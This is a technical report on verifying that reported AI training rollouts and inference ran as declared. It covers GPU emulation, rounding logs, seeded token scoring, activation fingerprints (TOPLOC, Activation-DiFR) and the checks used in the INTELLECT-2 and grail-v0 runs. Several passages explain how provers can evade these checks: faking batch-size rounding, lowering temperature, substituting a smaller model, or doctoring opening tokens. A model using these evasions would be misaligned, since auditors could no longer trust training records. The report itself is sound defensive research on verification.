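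The verifier doesn't always need the same GPU model as the original run. In Cankaya's tests with a 1,134-token prompt, two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 produced identical internal values. But the A40 and A100 produced different values, even though both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, so recording only the chip generation isn't enough.

The prover doesn't have to save the model's internal values either. Cankaya suggests hashing just one late value, such as the last layer's output at the last token of a long text. That output depends on nearly all the earlier computation, so a matching hash is strong evidence that everything before it matched too. A hash doesn't show where a mismatch began, but the logprobs that trainers often save for every token could help locate it.

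### Emulating a GPU on a CPU

A verifier may not have the prover's type of GPU, or may not trust any GPU it can buy. Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator in C and Python that runs on ordinary CPUs and predicts every bit of a model's internal values.

An A100 tensor core's basic operation adds eight products to a running total. To reproduce the result bit for bit, an emulator computes the products exactly and finds the largest exponent among the nine numbers. It aligns the numbers to that exponent in a 26-bit window and drops any bits that fall outside. Then it adds them as integers and truncates the sum to FP32. Since the running total affects the alignment, the emulator must also process the groups of products in the kernel's order.

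*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the cut-off by adding the products 1, −1 and a tiny third number, so the exact sum is the third number. On Ampere GPUs, the result is correct when that number is 2⁻²⁴ but 0 when it is 2⁻²⁵. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 keep one more bit.

The GPU's built-in approximations of exponentials, reciprocals and square roots can be off by up to two units in the last digit. Cankaya ran these instructions on real GPUs for every possible input and saved the results in tables. The table for the base-2 exponential alone takes up four gigabytes.

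The emulator adds numbers in the same order as each kernel and rounds to bfloat16 wherever the GPU writes a bfloat16 result to memory. Compiler optimizations can also change the exact bits. In the attention kernel FlashAttention-2, for example, the compiler merges one multiplication with the addition that follows, so the GPU rounds once instead of twice. In the normalization layer, the compiler replaces a division with multiplication by a reciprocal.

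cuBLAS chooses matrix kernels by rules that NVIDIA doesn't publish, and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in its choices. But the library can report which kernel it would use for a given shape, so he queried it for the shapes a model needs and saved the results in a catalog for each GPU type. Building a catalog takes minutes, and hundreds of thousands of shapes fit in a few megabytes. Each kernel in the catalog adds numbers in one of four patterns.

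Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B. For the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, all of the emulator's values matched the GPU's on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 when the GPU used CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source kernel library. For the attention block, all 71 million values matched on an A100 with a 4,000-token text. The emulator also matched a full pass through all 36 layers on an A100, though only for texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

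cuBLAS was harder to match. On an H100 with a 100-token text, 37.9 percent of the values from one matrix multiplication differed, because cuBLAS had chosen a kernel from a proprietary family called nvjet. From 250 tokens up, every tested length matched.

This gap matters more for rollouts than the short text suggests. The tests processed whole texts at once, as in prefill, where the matrix has one row per token. In decode, it has one row per request in the batch, and batches often have fewer than 250 requests. Decode also uses attention kernels that split long texts, which the published tests don't cover. The emulator is strong evidence that software can reproduce GPU arithmetic exactly, but nobody has yet used it to replay a decoded rollout.

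The emulator also handles only the forward pass of dense models. Cankaya expects mixture-of-experts models to need no new arithmetic, since their routers and experts use operations the emulator already has. The backward pass is a bigger task because some of its common kernels use atomic adds.

### Recovering arithmetic that NVIDIA doesn't publish

Emulation depends on knowing how the hardware and closed libraries add numbers, which researchers have found ways to infer from the outputs. Hawkeye tests every subset of the products in a tensor-core operation. It fills the subset with large numbers that cancel, then with zeros, and compares the two results. If the bits match, the chip must sum that subset separately before combining it with the rest. Ampere sums the running total and the first eight products, then adds the other eight. Hopper adds all 16 products and the running total in one stage.

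Badash and colleagues turned the results into CPU simulators for FP16, bfloat16 and FP8. All bits matched in 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. They have not yet put the simulators into a complete model, and attention needs further work.

Other groups have built similar models of the hardware. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), by Khattak and Mikaitis, covers nine NVIDIA GPUs, and Cankaya's emulator builds on it. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends the approach to several generations of AMD chips, which add products in quite different ways. An emulator for whole models on AMD hardware therefore looks feasible, but it would also need AMD's software kernels and special functions.

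Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) filled much of the gap in cuBLAS in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. To find where a kernel splits a sum, they put a tiny number at the start and moved a large number and its negative along the remaining positions, which otherwise held zeros. If the large number falls in the same part as the tiny one, the tiny number is lost to rounding before the large number and its negative cancel, and the result is zero. If the pair falls in a later part, it cancels there and the result is the tiny number. In one sum of 576 terms, the result was first nonzero when the pair reached position 192, which showed that the first part was 192 terms long.

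Yang and colleagues used the results to write GPU kernels that imitate cuBLAS. On a GB300, a recent NVIDIA GPU, the kernels matched cuBLAS on 110,753 of 110,813 random shapes. The other 60 didn't match because of a bug in cuBLAS, which occasionally leaves out the end of a sum. For one sum of 8,648 terms, it added only the first 8,640. Apart from this bug, the kernels also matched on the H100 and GB200. The tests included matrices with a single row, so they cover shapes that occur in decode. However, Yang and colleagues analyzed attention only in theory and did not test a training run.

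### The cost of replay on CPUs

Cankaya argues that CPUs are fast enough because a verifier rechecks only a small random sample. His example is a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and a daily sample of 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens each. The basic arithmetic would need about three large server CPUs. He expects emulation to raise this at least tenfold, to 30 CPUs or more.

Hawkeye's timings suggest that emulation takes much more computation. On an Apple M4 Pro, its simulator took 48 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in bfloat16 with Hopper's arithmetic, or about 2.9 billion operations per second. At that speed, Cankaya's daily sample would need more than 15,000 such machines, and a single 10,000-token rollout from a 32-billion-parameter model would take one machine about two and a half days. Badash and colleagues describe their program as a baseline and leave optimizations,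 such as a GPU version that uses integer arithmetic, to future work. For now, emulation seems better suited to settling a few disputes than to routine checks.

### Auditing by running the request again

With matching hardware, an auditor can check a run by comparing bytes. In EigenAI's platform, each request specifies the software container, GPU type, driver version, sampling settings and seed. The operator runs the request, encrypts it together with the answer, and publishes both with a signed receipt that contains their hashes. Anyone can challenge the result for a limited time. If someone does, a group of verifiers decrypts the request inside protected hardware, runs it again and votes on whether the bytes match. If fewer than two thirds confirm the answer, the operator loses money it deposited in advance.

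Unlike Cankaya, EigenAI's developers modified the inference engine, the open-source program llama.cpp, by writing matrix kernels with a fixed addition order and no atomic additions. These kernels reached 95 to 98 percent of cuBLAS's throughput. The receipt doesn't include a batch size, because the kernels are meant to give the same result at any batch size.

In 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, the receipts' hashes of the prompt, logits and tokens always matched. They never matched between an A100 and an H100, though the logits differed by only about one part in ten million. A training run would need a longer record than these receipts, because each receipt identifies one fixed model and reinforcement learning changes the weights at every step.

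### Logging the rounding decisions themselves

An earlier scheme lets the auditor use a different GPU without emulating the original one. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) have the trainer compute each layer in 64-bit precision and round the result to 32 bits. Two GPUs usually disagree only in the last digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding removes the difference unless the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

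Suppose the only available numbers are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The trainer's GPU computes 1.0499, which rounds down to 1.0, while the auditor's GPU computes 1.0501, which would round up to 1.1. The trainer logs "down", so the auditor also rounds down and gets 1.0.

However, the auditor must not copy every rounding decision. If the trainer gets 1.1001 and the auditor gets 1.0999, the trainer rounds down to 1.1, but the auditor has to round up to reach the same number. Following a logged "down" would take the auditor to 1.0. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" whenever a result is already close to an available number.

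This continues through the forward and backward passes, so the scheme covers the part of training that Cankaya's emulator leaves out. Both sides regularly hash the weights and arrange the hashes in a tree. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first interval where the two runs diverge, and a judge has to recompute only that interval.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. They used three types of NVIDIA GPU, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. The trainer and auditor ended with identical weights in every pairing.

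| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Trainer's time | 28 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Auditor's time | 31 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Compressed log | 96 MB | 20 MB |

The auditor had to correct at most about 25 values per step, so nearly all of the log was unnecessary, but the trainer can't know in advance which entries will matter. Each GPT-2 step processed only 512 tokens, so the log took up about 40 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the earlier example of a reinforcement-learning step with 40 million tokens would produce about 1.6 terabytes of log, even with a model as small as GPT-2. Large models also rely on fast 16-bit arithmetic, so computing every layer in 64 bits would make them far slower.

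The experiments did not cover training on several GPUs at once or a trainer who falsifies the log. A single false entry can't change a result much, but a dishonest trainer could make many.

Srivastava and colleagues also found that the same PyTorch seed can produce different random numbers on different GPUs. Across the five GPU types they tested, the numbers matched only when the program requested no more than 40,960 at a time. Inference engines often generate over 100,000 noise values for each token, so a verifier on a different GPU should check the noise as well as the logits.

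### Applying the record to rollouts

For rollouts, Cankaya's method needs far less storage. In the same example, generating 4,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens in batches of 250 takes 160,000 forward passes. Recording the batch size for each pass as a four-byte number takes 640 kilobytes, compared with 160 megabytes for the tokens.

Recording the batch size alone may not be enough to recompute the exact bits. Some attention kernels split a text based on the whole batch, so the lengths of the other requests can matter even when every request is decoding. The prover can record these lengths by logging only when each request joins or leaves, since each one normally grows by one token per step. The log also needs to include where the engine split long prompts, how much text it reused from the prefix cache, and whether it dropped and recomputed a request when memory ran short.

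A verifier who replays on a GPU has to run batches of the recorded shape. Cankaya never saw the text of the other requests in a batch affect a result, so dummy text of the same length can usually replace it. Exceptions include FP8 formats that use one scaling factor for the whole batch. Mixture-of-experts software that runs a separate matrix multiplication for each expert may be another, because the text of the other requests then determines how many rows each expert receives.

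Even with dummy text, checking one rollout in a batch of 250 takes nearly as much compute as checking all 250, so it makes more sense to check the whole batch. But in a busy engine a batch has no clear beginning or end, because a new rollout takes the place of each one that finishes, and a group of 250 soon contains rollouts that started at different times. The natural unit to check is therefore everything one server generated between two weight updates. If 16 servers shared the work, each random draw would cover a sixteenth of the step, and the verifier could check fewer draws with the same compute.

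An emulator avoids this problem. Rows in a batch don't mix, so if the emulator is told which kernel ran, it can compute one rollout without the others. Since the tokens are already known, it could also process many positions in parallel while still adding numbers in the same order as decode.

Unlike batch-invariant kernels, logging lets a dishonest prover influence the output by choosing the batch size. The prover could generate the same rollout at several batch sizes until a near-tie between tokens goes the way it wants, then submit that version with its true log. Every version would replay perfectly, so replay wouldn't reveal the selection. To prevent this, the prover and verifier would have to agree in advance on how the engine groups requests, and the engine's scheduling would also have to be repeatable.

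### Rounding as evidence of what ran

Cankaya sees an advantage in the sensitivity of ordinary kernels, because their rounding is evidence of how the prover ran the model. Suppose a developer declares batches of 200 rollouts but secretly adds 56 requests to each one. Ordinary kernels often round differently in a batch of 256 than in a batch of 200, so an exact replay with 200 would often fail. Batch-invariant kernels would give the declared rollouts the same bits with or without the extra requests, so the replay would not reveal them. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could even require kernels whose rounding depends on a property the verifier wants to check.

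The rounding is incomplete evidence of the batch size, since some neighboring batch sizes give the same bits and the differences disappear in long prefills. The verifier also can't tell from the rounding what the other requests contain. If the developer declares the true batch size of 256 but lies about 56 of the texts, the other 200 will still match, so the verifier has to recheck all 256. Secret requests that run in separate forward passes leave no trace in the declared rollouts.

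Work by Yang and colleagues also suggests a way to fake the evidence. Their kernels separate the order of addition from how the GPU schedules the work. A prover could probably use similar kernels to process 256 requests while rounding as cuBLAS would for 200. In their tests, imitation kernels ran at 50 to 100 percent of cuBLAS's speed on single multiplications, so the trick might reduce throughput, but not prohibitively. The verifier would then need other evidence of the batch size, such as the time each pass took.

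Batch size is also visible only in an exact replay. Cankaya measured whether a verifier could detect a false claim when replaying on a different type of GPU, an A100 in place of an H100 or the reverse. He divided the average difference caused by the false claim and the hardware together by the difference caused by the hardware alone. A ratio near 1 means the verifier can't distinguish the false claim from hardware noise.

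| What the prover misstated | Ratio in prefill | Ratio in decode |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weight format | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention implementation | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size, between 1 and 17 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Tensor parallelism, on 1, 2 or 4 GPUs | 0.90 | not tested |

A different weight format or attention kernel is easy to detect, but a different batch size or number of GPUs is not. Using the same type of GPU isn't enough if the verifier rescores the text in prefill. When Cankaya rescored decoded text this way on an A100, the ratio for batch size was 0.98, because the difference between prefill and decode hid the effect of batch size.

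## Tests that accept a recorded rollout within a tolerance

A verifier who can't recreate the prover's rounding can still rescore a rollout and judge whether the differences look like ordinary numerical noise. The verifier can do this on a different type of GPU, in prefill, and without a log of batch sizes. It needs a score that stays low for honest rollouts and rises when the prover used a different model, number format or sampler.

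Cryptographic proofs would avoid statistical judgments, but they have been far too slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) cites a system called zkLLM that took 986 seconds per token to create a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days.

### Scoring tokens against the seed

Token-DiFR asks the least of the prover, who supplies only the tokens, the seed and the sampling settings. The verifier rescores the text with the seeded noise to find its own choice at each position. The score is the gap between that token's total and the recorded token's total:

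δ = (ℓ_v + T · g_v) − (ℓ_r + T · g_r),

where v is the verifier's choice, r is the recorded token, ℓ is a logit, g is the noise and T is the temperature. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. In the earlier example of a near-tie, the verifier's total was 2.32 for token B and 2.31 for the recorded token A, so the gap is 0.01. Much larger gaps appear when the seed is wrong. In that case, a tenth of Llama-3.1-8B's tokens fell short by 2.16 or more.

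If the verifier's top-k or top-p cut-off excludes the recorded token, the gap is infinite. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap every score:

score = min(δ, Δ_max).

The cap is set from the gaps in honest runs. A cap at the 99.9th percentile works well for detecting quantization, which shifts many tokens slightly, because it keeps a few honest outliers from dominating the average. A cap at the 99.999th percentile is better for detecting bugs that change a few tokens a lot. A well-chosen cap can reduce the number of tokens the verifier needs by more than a factor of five.

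A single token is weak evidence, because over 98 percent of tokens typically match exactly in honest runs, and over 95 percent often still match when the prover has made a minor change to the setup. The verifier therefore averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold calibrated on honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer. The honest setups used one or four GPUs, either H200s or A100s, and the verifier rescored everything with vLLM on one H200. In the altered setups, the prover used the wrong seed, 4-bit weights, an FP8 key-value cache, or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

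They measure detection by AUC, the probability that a random batch of tokens from the altered setup scores higher than a random honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the table shows a stricter version, also 0.5 for guessing, that counts only thresholds at which the verifier would wrongly flag less than 1 percent of honest batches.

| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 |
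|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

In the paper's headline result, 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999. The 300-token figure is based on the ordinary AUC, and a verifier who can tolerate few false alarms should plan for closer to 1,000. Smaller changes take thousands of tokens to detect. With the two 8-billion-parameter models, detecting the FP8 cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000.

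A reasoning rollout of 10,000 tokens might therefore provide enough evidence on its own, although these tests drew tokens at random from many texts, and tokens within one rollout vary less. Shorter rollouts have to be pooled, and the result then applies to the whole pool. If one rollout in a hundred came from a quantized model, averaging would divide its extra score by 100.

### When honest runs differ too much

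Token-DiFR never detected the temperature change in the table, because the honest runs used for calibration differed too much among themselves. The reason is visible in the formula. Suppose the prover samples at 1.1, the verifier rescores at 1.0, and the logits are identical. The prover picked r because ℓ_r + 1.1 g_r was at least as large as ℓ_v + 1.1 g_v. Rearranging this gives

δ ≤ 0.1 · (g_r − g_v).

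Two noise values rarely differ by more than a few units, so the gap is usually at most a few tenths. In the measurements for Qwen3-30B-A3B, one in a thousand of the tokens that weren't excluded had a gap above 0.21. In honest text from a single A100, one token in a thousand had a gap above 4.02.

The result changes if the verifier calibrates only on runs that match its own setup. Karvonen and colleagues compared three calibration sets for this model:

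| Honest runs used for calibration | 4-bit weights or wrong seed | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM on one H200, like the verifier | detected | detected | detected |
| vLLM on H200s and A100s, one or four GPUs | detected | detected | missed |
| The same plus Hugging Face Transformers | detected | hard to detect | missed |

When the setups matched, 99.9 percent of this model's tokens agreed with the verifier's choices, compared with about 95 percent for the Hugging Face runs. The two smaller models showed almost no such difference. Karvonen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the mixture-of-experts design or the software was responsible.

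The Hugging Face runs also show why excluded tokens matter. Their average gap was 0.06, slightly more than the 4-bit model's 0.05, so an average that ignored excluded tokens would have made the honest software look worse. But the verifier's cut-offs excluded 1.14 percent of the 4-bit model's tokens and only 0.24 percent of the Hugging Face ones. If each excluded token counts as a gap of 5, the averages become about 0.11 for the 4-bit model and 0.07 for the Hugging Face runs, which probably explains why the test could still separate them.

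A simple average can also miss rare errors. In a simulated bug, the sampler chose at random between the model's top two tokens 1 percent of the time, which resembles a prover occasionally editing a token by hand. The average score revealed the bug in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Karvonen and colleagues then set every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero, so that only extreme gaps counted, and detection became perfect at 10,000 tokens. They recommend running several such statistics together, which adds little work once the verifier has the logits.

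A verifier can't tell from a high score alone what caused it. In a test of five companies that served Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0, Groq's score was consistent with its advertised near-bfloat16 setup and SiliconFlow's with its advertised FP8. The other three scored higher. Two of those used an older prompt template, which probably accounted for much of the difference. A verifier of training rollouts can avoid this confusion by working from the exact input tokens.

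### Other samplers

The gap formula assumes Gumbel-max sampling. For inverse-transform sampling, where one uniform number u selects a segment between 0 and 1, Karvonen and colleagues propose a different score. If the recorded token's segment runs from C₁ to C₂, the verifier computes

log[Φ((C₂ − u)/σ) − Φ((C₁ − u)/σ) + ε],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the typical size of the numerical noise, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. The bracket is roughly the probability that noise of this size would put u inside the recorded token's segment. A number just outside the segment therefore costs little, and one far away costs a lot.

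For samplers with no convenient formula, the verifier can add random noise to its own logits about 1,000 times, sample with the shared seed each time, and count how often the recorded token comes up. This method could also cover some forms of speculative decoding, but it distinguishes poorly between rare events.

Copying the prover's sampler is easy with open-source engines, where the core code usually takes a few dozen lines.

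### Comparing internal values

A verifier who can compare the model's internal values, or activations, needs far fewer tokens than one who can compare only tokens. Activations differ slightly at every position, while a matching token provides no direct evidence about the arithmetic that produced it. The prover has to save a compressed version of the activations during generation because the full values would take too much space. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last layer outputs 4,096 numbers per token, which take 8,192 bytes in bfloat16.

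**Activation-DiFR** compresses them by random projection. From a shared seed, both sides generate the same matrix P with k rows, where k might be 8. The prover computes f = P a from its activations a and saves these k numbers. The verifier rescores the text, computes f̂ = P â from its own activations â, and measures the distance

d = ‖f − f̂‖₂.

Each saved number is a weighted sum of all the activations. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about random projections, guarantees that distances between the compressed vectors stay roughly proportional to those between the originals.

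Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B from two tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting the FP8 cache took about 16 tokens by the stricter measure, compared with 10,000 for Token-DiFR.

TOPLOC, the older method, saves only the largest activations. Rounding affects small activations most, because many of them are what remains after large numbers cancel. Ong and colleagues compared the exponents of Llama-3.1-8B's activations between generation and rescoring, at the 2,048th generated token across 2,000 texts. The exponents matched for 99.5 percent of the 128 largest values, but for only 91.5 percent of all 4,096.

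Every 32 tokens, the prover takes the 128 largest values and their positions. Storing both directly would take six bytes per value, so TOPLOC saves space by storing a polynomial instead. Just as two points determine a line, 128 points determine a curve of degree 127. The prover treats each value's 16 bits as a whole number and finds the polynomial that passes through all 128 points, working modulo a fixed number to avoid rounding. It stores the 128 coefficients at two bytes each, plus two bytes for a number that shortens the positions. The total is 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about eight bytes per token.

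The verifier finds the 128 largest values in its own prefill pass and evaluates the polynomial at those positions. If the prover's list included a position, the polynomial returns the prover's value. Otherwise it returns an essentially arbitrary number. For bfloat16, the verifier accepts if all three of these conditions hold:

- at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ;
- where the exponents agree, the remaining digits (the mantissa, a whole number from 0 to 127) differ by at most 10 on average;
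- the median difference is at most 8.

The honest runs used A100s and RTX 4090s, one or two GPUs, and three attention kernels, and at most 28 exponents differed. In dishonest runs, at least 125 differed when the prover used a different model, and at least 67 when it added a short hidden instruction to praise tacos. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or negatives, but they chose the thresholds after looking at these same error statistics, so the perfect score partly reflects fitting the thresholds to the data.

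Researchers disagree about how well TOPLOC detects quantization. Jaghouar and colleagues, who used it in INTELLECT-2, say it reliably detects quantized models. Karvonen and colleagues say one fixed threshold for all models misses changes as small as quantization. Ong and colleagues, who developed TOPLOC, found only a small margin between FP8 and bfloat16 and suspect that telling them apart may require matching hardware and attention kernels. Their caution seems justified, since the published tests with clear margins all involved bigger changes than a switch to FP8.

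Karvonen and colleagues also compared how much data the two methods need to detect an FP8 cache from 32 tokens. They varied the number of values saved per token and the number of tokens covered. The table gives the bytes per token needed to reach an AUC of 0.999 by the stricter measure.

| Model and GPUs | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, both sides on H200s | 0.31 | 0.63 |
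| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both sides on H200s | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, prover on A100, verifier on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

Activation-DiFR needed about 26 times as much storage for detection when the GPUs differed, but the amount is still manageable. At 7.25 bytes per token, the earlier example of a training step with 40 million tokens would need 290 megabytes, less than twice the size of the tokens themselves.

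### What activations leave open

Matching activations show only that the recorded text is consistent with the declared model, not that the model sampled it. In the tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR was no better than guessing, by the stricter measure, at detecting a wrong seed, although it detected 4-bit weights almost immediately.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that this matters less for paid inference, because a company that secretly serves a cheaper model must still run the expensive one to produce valid activations, which cancels the savings. That argument doesn't carry over to verifying training, because a developer who wants to hide what a model learned may be willing to pay for an extra prefill pass.

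Reinforcement learning also makes it hard to tell which version of the weights produced the activations. Ong and colleagues list slight updates to a fine-tuned model among the changes that are much harder to detect. A training step changes few of the bfloat16 weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that less than 0.6 percent changed in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A prover who used weights from a step or two earlier could probably pass a test whose tolerance allows for differences between GPUs.

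### Testing without the seed

If the prover didn't record the seed, the verifier can fall back on cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the recorded tokens are under the declared model:

H = −(1/n) Σ log p_t,

where p_t is the verifier's probability for the recorded token at position t. A token with a probability of 50 percent contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of 1 percent contributes 4.6. The prover supplies only the text and the sampling settings, and the verifier checks whether the average is close to that of honest runs.

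Karvonen and colleagues estimate that cross-entropy needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect changes such as quantization. But cross-entropy detected the temperature change that Token-DiFR missed with pooled calibration. Sampling at a temperature of 1.1 makes improbable tokens slightly more common throughout, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's average cross-entropy rose from 0.27 to 0.29. A verifier who has the seed should compute both measures, because a prover can evade the cross-entropy test by lowering a quantized model's temperature until the average looks right. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, detection fell to near chance.

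The average also depends on what the text is about. A correct list of consecutive numbers scores much lower than a correct list of random ones. Reinforcement learning also shifts the average, because training changes how varied the model's answers are. In trial runs for INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues saw this variety fall at first and then rise after about 150 steps. A threshold set at the start of a run would soon be wrong. The verifier could reduce the problem by subtracting, at each position, the score expected under its own probabilities.

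### INTELLECT-2's checks on its volunteers

INTELLECT-2 applied tolerance tests to a real reinforcement-learning run in 2025. Its volunteers used different GPUs, so the tests could not rely on exact comparison. Each training step needed 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 prompts. Trusted validators checked the submitted files before the trainer could use them.

The volunteers' software created the TOPLOC proofs on the CPU while the GPU continued generating, which reduced throughput by only about 1 percent. The validators checked a random subset of the submissions, usually within a minute. If a submission failed, they rejected it, penalized the volunteer and removed the volunteer's machine from the pool. Volunteers didn't know which submissions the validators would check, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

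Jaghouar and colleagues knew that TOPLOC doesn't cover sampling, and added two checks for it. The first was meant to catch volunteers who end a text early to save computation. A rollout had to either reach the maximum length or finish with an end-of-text token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. This prevents a volunteer from cutting off a text at an arbitrary place, but they can still stop at the first position where the token's probability exceeds 0.1, even if the sampler would have continued. The check can also reject an honest rollout if the sampler happened to draw the end-of-text token when it was unlikely.

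The second check tested whether a smaller model had generated the text. The validator's prefill pass gives the large model's probability for every recorded token. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, honest sampling gives a distribution of these probabilities with one peak near 1, since the model is sure of most tokens. If a small model generated the text and the large one only processed it afterwards, a second peak appears near 0, from tokens the large model would hardly ever choose. They give no detection rates for this check.

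The validators also ran simpler checks. They recomputed the seeded choice of problems, checked the file's format, and confirmed that numbers such as rewards fell within set limits. None of the listed checks recomputed the reward, and the volunteers' own machines ran the programs that the model wrote for coding tasks, so a volunteer could apparently have reported a wrong answer as correct. Volunteers could not interfere through the logprobs, because the trainer computed its own. Jaghouar and colleagues had found vLLM's logprobs numerically unstable.

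The published seed rule determined the choice of problems but not the sampling noise, so a volunteer could still generate several answers and submit the one it preferred. The run also relied completely on the trainer and the validators being trustworthy. An outsider verifying a developer has to check the trainer too, and can't simply expel a participant and wait for new rollouts.

### How later runs changed the checks

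Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a later system with the same division of labor. Volunteers, called miners, generate the rollouts, and a central trainer updates the model. The first run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems.

Its proof of the internal values is smaller than TOPLOC's. For each token, the miner takes the 32 largest activations and sorts them into 16 size classes for each sign. The classes are logarithmic, so small rounding differences usually leave a value in the same class. The miner then multiplies the 32 class numbers b_i by shared random coefficients r_i and saves the sum,

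s = Σ r_i b_i,

in four bytes. The validator recomputes the sum at 16 positions and accepts a difference of up to 50 for early tokens, with more allowance later in the text. The growing tolerance fits the observation by Ong and colleagues that errors increase moderately with position.

Templar Research calculates that a miner who guesses a sum has a 0.16 percent chance of success, and that guessing all 16 sums is as hard as guessing a random 148-bit number. This assumes that all 121,921 possible sums are equally likely. But sums of 32 random terms cluster around zero, so always guessing zero would succeed at least 1 percent of the time for each sum. This reduces the difficulty from 148 bits to about 100 bits or less, but guessing is still impractical.

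Some miners cheated by generating text with a smaller model and then running it through the correct one to get valid proofs. Others changed the first few tokens of an answer to include a shortcut or the solution itself, which made the answers much shorter because the model no longer had to reason through the problem. Both groups passed the activation check because the correct model had processed their texts. This is the clearest evidence so far that the difference between text a model has processed and text it has sampled matters in practice.

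In response, Templar Research strengthened the check on token probabilities. It tried several measures of the distribution's shape, including one for two peaks, and found most of them too noisy. The 10th percentile of the probabilities was the best indicator, and the median helped in difficult cases. The validator computes both for the whole text, to detect a substituted model, and separately for the beginning, to detect a doctored opening.

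| | INTELLECT-2 | grail-v0 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values | 128 largest, 258 bytes per 32 tokens | 32 largest, 4 bytes per token, checked at 16 positions |
| Token probabilities | shape of the distribution | 10th percentile and median, for the whole text and its start |
| Logprobs | trainer computes its own | validator compares the miner's with its own |
| End of text | probability above 0.1 | probability consistent with the model |
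| Reward | within set limits | recomputed |
| Time of the check | before training | one six-minute window later, while the trainer already uses the rollouts |

The two systems also respond differently to failures. In grail-v0, a failed activation check leads to an immediate ban of about two hours, because false alarms almost never occurred. A low 10th percentile sometimes occurs in honest text, so the validator bans a miner only if a large share of its sampled rollouts has one.

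Checking rollouts late means the trainer doesn't have to wait, but false rollouts can influence one window of training before anyone notices. Templar Research considers this acceptable because it didn't destabilize training. A verifier who must certify what went into a model would have to undo the affected updates or reject that part of the run.

The developers later used the system with 7-billion-parameter models for mathematics and coding. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, the miners were anonymous and didn't disclose their hardware. The proof still used 32 values, four-byte sums and adaptive tolerances.

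A shared sampling seed would address both kinds of cheating more directly. With Token-DiFR, a smaller model's choices would differ from the verifier's far too often, and a planted solution would leave large gaps at the start of the text. But the miners would all have to use the same sampler, and Templar Research encourages them to write their own faster software. The best miner produced more than 7,000 rollouts per window, compared with about 128 for the standard program on one A100. Speculative decoding, a common way to gain speed, is also an attack that grail-v0's checks don't formally rule out.

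## How much difference a verifier can afford to accept

The tolerance has to be wide enough for honest developers to pass but narrow enough to catch a dishonest one who alters the run. Measurements on honest runs show how large the numerical noise is, but someone still has to decide how much of it to accept, and the right amount depends on what the verifier compares.

### What needs a tolerance

| What the verifier compares | Sensible tolerance |
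|---|---|
| Prompts, seeds, batch order | none |
| Tokens | none in regeneration; in rescoring, mismatches at near-ties |
| Logprobs | narrow for the average, wider for single positions |
| Activations | as measured on honest setups; none if the prover saved only a hash |
| Rewards | none if a fixed rule computes them from the recorded text |
| Updated weights | none on the same deterministic setup; otherwise a small fraction of the update |

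A token either matches or it doesn't, so a verifier has to set its tolerance by the number or kind of mismatches it accepts. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed 250 honest responses from each of four models with the original seeds. Between 0.40 and 1.75 percent of the tokens differed, and 41 to 87 percent of the responses contained at least one mismatch. A verifier that rejected every response with a mismatch would have rejected most honest responses from three of the four models. At these rates, a 10,000-token rollout would have 40 to 175 mismatches.

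Where mismatches occur is more informative than how many there are. When the two best candidate tokens were closest after the noise was added, 10 to 40 percent of the tokens changed, depending on the model. When the two candidates were furthest apart, fewer than 0.1 percent changed. A verifier can therefore accept many mismatches at near-ties and very few elsewhere.

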